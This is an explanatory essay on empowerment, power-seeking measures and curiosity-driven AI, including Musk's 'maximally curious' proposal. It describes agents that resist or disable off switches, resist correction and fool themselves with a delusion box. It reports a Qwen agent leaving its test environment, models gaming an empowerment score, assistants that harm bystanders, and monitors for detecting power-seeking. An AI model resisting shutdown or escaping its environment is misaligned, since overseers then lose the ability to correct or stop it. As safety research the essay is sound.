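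This argument relies on a comparison with animals, but engineers have options that animal trainers don't. They can stop a robot from learning, restore last month's copy, or keep its reward formula where the learning process can't change it. Minai could reply that a robot that has stopped learning will cope badly when its surroundings change. That is a real drawback, but for many jobs an owner might happily accept it. A dishwasher-loading robot, for example, could learn in a test kitchen and then stop learning.

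A related argument draws on human psychology. People often care more about interesting work than about extra pay, and in the 1970s Edward Deci found that paying people to solve puzzles could make them less interested in the puzzles. Perhaps a sufficiently advanced machine would also come to prefer its own rewards to the ones people offer it, which would make it hard to direct with rewards.

In the agents described so far, though, the balance between the two kinds of reward depends on β, which doesn't rise by itself when the agent gets cleverer. If β is 0.01, a more capable agent will be better at maximising a total in which curiosity counts for little. Deci's puzzle-solvers show that the two kinds of motivation can interfere with each other in people, but in an agent that adds the two rewards together, an extrinsic reward doesn't change the formula for the intrinsic one.

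Greater capability could still shift the balance between the bonus and the task indirectly. Suppose a more capable agent finds somewhere to loiter that earns a bonus of 2 per step instead of 0.5. Loitering for 100 steps now beats the task at any β above 0.05, so a β of 0.1 that was safe with the weaker agent would lead the stronger one to neglect its task. But a more capable agent may also learn faster, which would make the bonus fade sooner and send the agent back to the task. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by training agents of increasing size with the same bonus and β, and recording how much time each spends on its task.

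## Does maximising empowerment mean seeking power?

Guckelsberger and Salge remark that a robot maintaining its empowerment would try to stop others from shutting it down. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes, so a robot that is switched off has none.

The robot can behave this way without fearing death. Suppose it has 4 bits of empowerment in either of two rooms, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off in the first. Its expected empowerment is 3.6 bits in the first room and 4 in the second, so it will choose the second. If it could disable the switch instead, it would gain the same 0.4 bits.

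Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, modelled a robot with a safety device that turns it off within a set distance of a person. The robot's empowerment was zero inside that distance and low just outside it, because the person might step towards the robot. A robot maximising its empowerment would therefore keep away from people. If it could predict which way a person was about to walk, it could safely stay closer on the opposite side.

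Similarly, a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game avoided standing in front of the human player it was supposed to help, because it assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it. Its designers reduced the problem by making it assume that the player would never do anything to destroy the companion's empowerment. The same fix would make a robot with an off switch assume that nobody will ever use the switch, and a robot that learns from experience might stop assuming this.

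### Two ways to measure power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a reward. Their measure, which they write as POWER, averages how well the agent could do over many such goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

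V(s) is the best return the agent could get from state s under a given goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the sum of future rewards into an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent can go straight to any of several places and stay there, and each place has a random reward between 0 and 1. With only one place to go, it gets 0.5 on average. With two, it can choose the better one, which raises the average to about 0.67. The table compares this average with empowerment.

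| Places to choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

POWER and empowerment both increase with the number of options. POWER levels off, because the best of a thousand options is hardly better than the best of five hundred, but empowerment increases by one bit each time the number of options doubles.

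This difference affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of leading to about a million options (20 bits) or to a single dead end (0 bits). Its expected empowerment is 10 bits, so an agent maximising empowerment would choose it over a guaranteed 512 options (9 bits). But the gamble's average POWER is only 0.75, compared with 0.998 for the 512 options, so an agent that didn't yet know its goal would do much better to decline.

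POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. A dial with 1,024 settings gives an agent 10 bits of empowerment even if none of those goals involves the dial, but the dial then adds nothing to POWER.

Turner and colleagues note that empowerment also ignores what happens on the way to the final state. Suppose a robot enters a building, passes through one of two rooms and ends up in one of two yards. In one building, each room leads to its own yard, while in another, each room leads to both. The robot has 1 bit of empowerment in either building, because it can end up in two different yards. But in the second building it can choose the room and the yard separately, which helps if its goal involves both. In another example, empowerment depends on whether the agent looks an odd or an even number of steps ahead, so it never settles on one value as the agent looks further ahead. They accept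 that a modified version of empowerment could deal with these cases.

### Power as a means and as an end

The measure was part of an attempt to settle an argument about whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that they would, whatever their goals, because power helps with almost anything. Power would then be an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps with something else, and not a terminal goal, pursued for its own sake. Others thought this idea simply projected human ambitions onto machines.

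Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it best to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of three rooms, where it can stay indefinitely, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does better to stay on in the other 18. With a thousand rooms, it would do better to be off in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

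The same reasoning applies to *Pac-Man* if we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with some other reward. The player can reach only one final screen by dying immediately, but thousands of other situations by staying alive, so most rewards favour staying alive.

These results apply to agents that behave optimally in a fully observable world with a finite number of states. The results also treat every assignment of rewards alike, whereas designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues say clearly that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

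Seeking power isn't always the best way to reach a goal. Suppose the north road leads to three towns, and the north-east road is a quicker way to two of them. If the towns have random rewards between 0 and 1, the north road gives more POWER, 0.75 against 0.67. But a traveller who wants to reach the best town should take the north road only if the north-east road doesn't go there, which happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers.

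An agent maximising its empowerment would always take the north road, because three possible destinations give it 1.58 bits of empowerment and two give it only 1 bit. If it could then wait where the road divides, it would stay there, since entering any one town would mean giving up the other two. Unlike an agent with a destination, it would keep its options open without using them to reach one of the towns.

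The off switch is a more persistent problem for a robot that maximises empowerment, because being off always means having no options. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a parcel has no reason to avoid the switch once the parcel has arrived. Designers can't remove the empowerment-maximising robot's incentive by choosing a better task, because the incentive comes from the reward itself. In this sense, maximising empowerment does mean seeking power, though how much power depends on the rest of the design.

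Whether an agent that maximises empowerment seeks power depends mostly on its horizon, or how far it looks ahead. If a robot looks three seconds ahead and a person needs ten seconds to reach the switch, the robot has no reason to react for the first seven. The agent that balanced a pendulum upright looked only three steps ahead, and nobody would expect it to seek control of anything beyond the pendulum. But a short horizon also makes an agent less useful, so engineers have a reason to extend it.

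Limited senses restrict what an agent will try to control. A robot that senses only the position of its own wheels gains nothing from a bank account, because it couldn't observe what the money did. Limited senses do less to prevent the robot from resisting shutdown, because it would lose control of its wheels if it were switched off. It would have a reason to interfere whenever it could tell that someone was about to switch it off.

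A task reward can outweigh the empowerment reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for letting its owner switch it off, but loses 4 bits of empowerment by doing so. It will let her if each bit is worth less than 0.25 points. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot that followed a person while trying to keep its own empowerment high. The robot avoided a narrow passage between it and the person because going through would have restricted its movements.

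### Robots that look after our options

Salge and Polani's main proposal is to have robots maximise people's empowerment as well as their own. They wanted an alternative to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm, and a robot with very different senses from ours would have more trouble applying the word. Salge and Polani therefore replaced each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate:

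- **Safety:** human empowerment, or how much the person's actions can affect what she later observes.
- **Obedience:** transfer empowerment, or how much the person's actions can affect what the robot later observes.
- **Self-preservation:** the robot's own empowerment.

Transfer empowerment rewards a robot for responding reliably to a person. If the robot always moves in the direction she points, and she can point in four directions, the transfer empowerment is 2 bits. If it moves in a random direction half the time, the transfer empowerment drops to about 0.45 bits. It is zero if the robot ignores her or moves somewhere she can't influence it.

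In one of their simulations, a laser barrier blocked a person's way but couldn't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because she could then walk past. The robot had a reason to do this only when she was close enough to the barrier to get through. It also had a reason not to stand right next to her, where it would block her way.

The companion in the dungeon game used a weighted sum of several kinds of empowerment. In one scene, it saved itself first because the player had more health. It then killed two enemies who threatened the player, although nobody had programmed this sequence.

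The three quantities can conflict, for example over an off switch. A working switch gives a person one more way to affect the robot, so disabling it lowers transfer empowerment. Suppose she has seven other commands. With the switch she has eight options, or 3 bits, and without it she has 2.81 bits, a loss of 0.19. If the robot has 4 bits of its own and there is a 10 per cent chance that she will press the switch, disabling it raises the robot's expected empowerment by 0.4 bits. A robot that gave equal weight to its own empowerment and transfer empowerment, and looked only one step ahead, would disable the switch. It would leave the switch alone only if it gave its own empowerment less than about half as much weight as transfer empowerment.

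Leaving out the robot's own empowerment would remove that reason. Salge and Polani don't claim their three quantities are a complete guide to ethical behaviour, and they treat these quantities as secondary to the robot's job.

### Training an assistant to stop

Later researchers dropped the robot's own empowerment and concentrated on the person's, so that an assistant could help without guessing what someone wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier attempts. In 2020 Du and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random sequences of actions. In 2024 Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment. Both groups worked mostly with simple grid worlds and video games.

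Effective empowerment is the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later. It is easier to calculate than the original measure, but it does not count options that she keeps open but never uses.

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often begin well and then carry on too far, making decisions that the programmer wanted to make. The new method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write only the predictable part. For each place in an existing program, it selects

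suggestion = the longest stretch of text for which −log₂ p(text) < η

Here p(text) is the probability that a language model gives to that stretch, and η (eta) is a threshold. With η at 0.32, the probability has to stay above 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 0.84, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.42, so the suggestion stops after three. The programmer probably has a decision to make at the fourth token.

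This relates to empowerment because the mutual information between the next token and the rest of the program can't exceed that token's entropy. If anyone could guess what the programmer will type, typing it gives her little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well do it. But a token that is hard to guess, such as a variable's name, may still make no difference to what the program does, so some of the places where the assistant stops won't matter much.

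Another language model, Gemma 3, stood in for human programmers. The assistants trained on its attempts to solve 4,138 competition programming questions. In a test on 554 new problems, Gemma 3 accepted or rejected each of the assistant's suggestions and added a few tokens of its own. On average, it solved nearly three times as many problems with Empower as with an assistant trained only to continue the text.

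In the more important test, 18 people each tried two assistants for 15 minutes without knowing which was which. One was an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

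Most participants (78 per cent) chose Empower as the assistant they would enjoy using more. A smaller majority (61 per cent) found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily have been due to chance.

The study is reasonable evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less. It is weaker evidence that the assistant empowered them, because it measured their preferences and their use of the suggestions, not how much more they could do. Participants accepted roughly 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other model. The test also used a much looser threshold, η = 4, which allows suggestions with a probability as low as 1 in 16.

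Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent, but say their own method doesn't pose this risk. That seems right for a program that finishes lines of code. It is less clear for an assistant that handles someone's money or correspondence, because it could gain a good deal of power on that person's behalf.

### Options a person may not want

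The optimistic view is that being able to do more will help people get whatever they turn out to want. Jacob Cannell argues for this view in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. The argument is strongest for people who don't yet know what they want, such as a student choosing her school subjects.

But more options don't always make an agent better off. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. If we count only the number of offers, three bad ones are worth 1.58 bits and one excellent one is worth 0 bits. Turner and colleagues' measure would favour the excellent offer if the goals it averages over included being well paid.

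People also give up options on purpose. A man who is trying to quit smoking may ask a friend to hide his cigarettes. An assistant that maximised his empowerment over the next hour would give them back. One that maximised it over thirty years might leave them hidden, because illness would take away far more options than the cigarettes provide. A longer horizon doesn't resolve every case, though. Someone who promises to look after her sister's children has fewer options for years, and she may be glad of it.

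An assistant also needs an accurate model of the person. If it assumes that a woman in a wheelchair can climb stairs, it will count the upper floor among her options and have no reason to call the lift. Salge and Polani's robot needed a model of what the person could do and sense. Empower avoids this requirement by using a language model to predict what the user will type, but it can mistake an unusual habit for an important decision.

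### Helping one person at another's expense

The companion in the dungeon game killed the player's enemies, whose empowerment wasn't part of its reward. An assistant in an office or a hospital would also be surrounded by people whose empowerment wasn't rewarded, but most of them wouldn't be enemies. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so nobody else can get one.

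They tested the problem in small grids of 25 cells, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each got a point for reaching a goal, which then moved somewhere else. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move the boxes. The experimenters compared the bystander's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random:

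disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander was worse off, with 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others worked out the user's goal and helped the user achieve it.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
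|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander without aiming to. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so never helped the user.

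The most striking figure, 96 per cent, is for assistants that inferred the user's goal. They often froze the bystander, perhaps because they treated its movements as interference. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because they already assumed it would move at random and planned around it.

The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small, so an assistant that affected bystanders only by chance might leave them worse off in about half of the layouts, which is close to several of these figures. The paper also measures the loss against a random assistant, which would sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident. An assistant that leaves the box alone therefore counts as disempowering the bystander, even though it has changed nothing. The clearest result is the difference between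 the two objectives once the assistant could move any box, because the range of possible layouts was the same for both.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment. In a real office, the assistant would need to know what every bystander was able to do.

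### Measuring the power of language models

Most language-model agents aren't trained to maximise empowerment, but researchers can still measure how much they have. Song and colleagues developed a method called EELMA that estimates effective empowerment from a record of what an agent saw and did:

empowerment = average of [log₂ p(later state | present state, action) − log₂ p(later state | present state)]

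If typing a password raises the probability of reaching an administrator's page from 0.1 to 0.8, that result contributes 3 bits. Text makes this harder to calculate because different words can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". EELMA turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar lists, and trains neural networks to estimate the difference in the formula. In two simple games, its estimates agreed well with direct calculations of empowerment.

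Song and colleagues suggest using empowerment to measure an agent's general ability without writing tasks for it. In three of the four kinds of website they tested, agents with more empowerment did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. When they pooled all the websites, the correlation was only 0.39. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to today's much stronger ones.

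One exception was a Qwen model that scored high on empowerment but did badly on tasks that used a copy of the website Reddit. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it had left the test environment and gone to real websites. This makes empowerment a poor measure of success at the task, but a monitor that detected an agent leaving its test environment would be useful. The other exception was in a simulated shop's customer service, where the smallest models scored highest because they kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. A monitor would have flagged these models even though they were achieving almost nothing.

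Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure would detect an agent gaining access to more of a system. They hid a username and password on a website and gave an agent 182 tasks that required it to log in. GPT-4o found the details and logged in 137 times. Typing correct login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing wrong ones scored −0.094. (The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't.) Most of the difference came from the password, perhaps because a correct username is no use without it.

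A monitor like this could flag important moments without anyone having to list them in advance. It can't distinguish between an agent that seeks access for its own sake and one that needs it for the task, as the agent did here. It also misses influence over what people or other agents believe and decide, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that persuaded an engineer to leave it switched on might gain a lot of power that the measure wouldn't detect.

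## Would a very curious AI be good for people?

One way to make an AI look after people is to reward it for keeping their options open. Elon Musk has proposed relying on curiosity instead. He thinks a very curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

### More interesting than rocks

Musk described the idea in July 2023, in a live audio talk about his AI company, xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people. He concluded that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

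Musk has since kept the idea but hedged it. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he expected that AI would "most likely" be good for people, and he wanted to be there to see it whatever the outcome (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

Musk gave a longer version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which requires being curious and continuing to exist. He argued that an AI with this mission would therefore want intelligence to last and spread, and would care about humanity's future because it would want to find out where humanity is going.

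The point about existing gives an AI a reason to preserve itself or other AIs, but not to preserve people. The case for preserving people still rests on their being interesting to watch. Musk called these outcomes "only probabilities", and he doesn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He also said he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, which suggests he isn't counting on curiosity alone.

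It is unclear what "maximally curious" would mean in training. Musk suggested training models by testing their designs against the laws of physics, but that does not reward curiosity. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how xAI would stop its models from cheating to get reward, Musk talked about tools for tracing errors inside a model, which do not reward curiosity either.

### How a curious AI might treat people

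If Musk is right that a powerful AI would find people more interesting than anything else nearby, it would have a reason not to wipe them all out, because it could learn nothing more from them afterwards. But it could still treat them badly. A biologist fascinated by mice may breed them, cage them and dissect them. Shin mentions a darker example, a 1967 short story in which a computer keeps the last five people alive to torture them.

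An AI can often learn more by experimenting than by watching. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a city could cope for a month without electricity. It would learn almost nothing about this by watching the city on an ordinary day. Cutting off the power would settle the question and gain it 1 bit of information. An AI that maximised only information gain would cut off the power unless it expected to learn more in some other way, because its reward doesn't count the harm.

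Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. This isn't very comforting, because people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories. And many of those who protect chimpanzees act out of concern for them, which is a different motive from curiosity.

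Patel's best objection was that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would add only slightly to the number of robots, all identical, and would destroy the information associated with people. That is a good argument against wiping people out to make more copies of the same robot. It is weaker if the robots are all different, although Patel conceded that an AI might then keep both robots and people.

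Musk's answer also doesn't settle how many people an AI would keep. A poll of 10,000 randomly chosen people can usually estimate what share of humanity holds some opinion to within about 1 percentage point, and asking the other eight billion would add little precision. A curious AI might need only a fairly small sample to learn what people are like.

A curious AI might also lose interest in people, just as the robot dog on the play mat moved on from activities once it had learned them. The best defense of Musk's view is that human societies keep changing, so an AI might never finish learning about them. But wars and famines also change societies in unexpected ways, and curiosity alone gives an AI no reason to prefer peace.

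### Agents that only want to know

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes a theoretical agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. It resembles AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world, but it seeks knowledge instead of reward.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain that one version of the 2011 agent values its history of observations as

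value = −log₂ ξ(history)

Here ξ (xi) is the probability the agent gave to that history, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible, with more weight on the more likely ones. The value is higher when the agent's observations are less probable.

This works well in a world without randomness. There, an observation can be improbable only because the agent is unsure which world it is in, so every surprise rules out some possibilities. If the world contains randomness, the agent has the noisy-TV problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts the agent from working out which world it is in.

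Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved this by using information gain:

value = uncertainty about the world before observing − uncertainty afterwards

The uncertainty is the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a lamp is equally likely to be one that always flashes green or one that flashes red or green at random, with equal probability. The agent gives a red flash a probability of 0.25, so seeing one is worth 2 bits under the 2011 formula. It is worth 1 bit under the 2013 formula, because it removes the agent's 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Each later flash is worth another bit under the 2011 formula but nothing under the 2013 formula.

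Orseau and colleagues showed that the 2013 agent eventually learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it can't escape from. But only traps for the agent itself count, so an action that killed everyone in a city would not be a trap if the agent could carry on learning elsewhere.

Neither formula treats people differently from anything else in the environment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) groups knowledge seeking with empowerment and other motivations that depend only on how an agent and its environment interact, not on meanings assigned in advance. A knowledge-seeking agent treats a person as a source of information, as it would a star or an ant colony.

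Aslanides and colleagues describe these agents as models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms. The agents are still useful for checking Musk's proposal, because they are about the closest theoretical models we have of a maximally curious AI.

### Would the agent fool itself?

Knowledge seeking has one advantage over reward seeking. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would choose to falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that lets the agent change what it observes in any way it likes. A robot that could reprogram its own camera would have something similar.

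| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Reward it observes | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal seeker | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Knowledge of its environment | Does not use it consistently |

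The reward seeker doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per step, the agent expects an average of r without using the box, and p is the probability that there is a box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), because even in a world with no box the agent can't earn more than 1. It will therefore use the box by the time

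p > 1 / (2 − r)

If it normally earns 0.5 per step, it will do so by the time it is about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If it normally earns 0.9, the figure is about 91 per cent.

The knowledge seeker has no such incentive, because it wrote the program that the box runs. The box can only show it what it already knows, while hiding the real world. Orseau later gave this explanation in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he said that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. But he admitted that the 2011 agent might watch the static on a detuned television forever, and that this could reasonably count as deluding itself.

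Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as informal arguments, and their claim about the knowledge seeker applies to an ideal version that already knows how its environment works. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for artificial general intelligence because it would behave as designed, but an agent can behave as designed without being good for people.

They also considered what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's program. The reward seeker can get the maximum reward from the box for as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves as if its only purpose were to survive. The knowledge seeker still has to explore, because surviving doesn't teach it anything. But it would also try to prevent changes to its program, since it needs its intelligence to keep learning. Such an agent would therefore likely resist attempts to correct it or switch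 it off.

The argument about the box may not apply to the curious agents that people have built. The knowledge seeker has no reward signal and plans directly for futures in which it knows more, but an agent trained with random network distillation receives its curiosity reward as a number from a critic outside the part that learns. If it found a way to change that number, it could, like the reward seeker, give itself the maximum reward without learning anything.

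### Calculating what is worth knowing

Musk's proposal also assumes that a superintelligent AI would be curious in the first place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that it need not be in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that an intelligent agent has to investigate things it doesn't understand. But it doesn't have to enjoy investigating, because it can work out when information would be useful:

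value of information = expected result with the information − expected result without it

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a river by either of two bridges. One of them is closed, but the robot doesn't know which. Trying the wrong bridge first adds 20 minutes to the trip, so guessing adds 10 minutes on average, and the robot should make a one-minute phone call to ask. It has no reason to ask which of two equally likely painters painted the bridge. But the answer to either question would provide 1 bit of information, so an agent rewarded only for information gain would value them equally.

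Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the obvious objection that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery, such as buried treasure that a curious person finds by digging in an odd-looking patch of ground for no particular reason. They reply that an agent could learn from past cases what tends to be worth investigating. It might always look into a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured ground only when that took little effort.

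They think this would work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People enjoy stories about Thor throwing lightning bolts, but the mathematics that explains lightning often bores students. An AI that calculated the value of information would not have this problem, and it wouldn't spend time on useless puzzle games.

An AI without a feeling of curiosity would also have no reason to give itself one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare doing so to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People already open car doors when they need to, and someone who took the drug might stand there opening and closing the door without going anywhere.

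An AI that investigates only to serve another goal will stop when further investigation isn't worth the time and resources. In one example, an AI whose goal is tasty cheesecake might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying different kinds, then make the best one forever. If such an AI had been studying people to help it reach its goal, it would eventually stop studying them too.

### Could curiosity last?

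Musk could answer that xAI would make its AI curious on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation.

The strongest reply is that human drives, including curiosity, persist even when they no longer help people reproduce. Many people would refuse a pill that made them more productive by removing their curiosity. Training could similarly leave an AI with an interest in new things that continues after it stops helping with the AI's tasks.

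One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples supports this reply. They argue that an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to become one that made only useful discoveries. It would have a reason to replace its curiosity only if it explored for the sake of something else, or had other goals that mattered more.

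They come close to accepting this. In a footnote, they say that the pressure to become more efficient applies to AIs that don't already prefer to pursue information "in an emotional way". They also concede that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They still consider pure calculation the most likely outcome.

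They are more confident that any such instincts would differ from human curiosity. This is a problem for Musk even if the drive lasts, because he needs an AI that stays interested in people. An AI that got its early rewards for finding unusual errors in computer code might stay interested in unusual code and have no particular interest in the people who wrote it.
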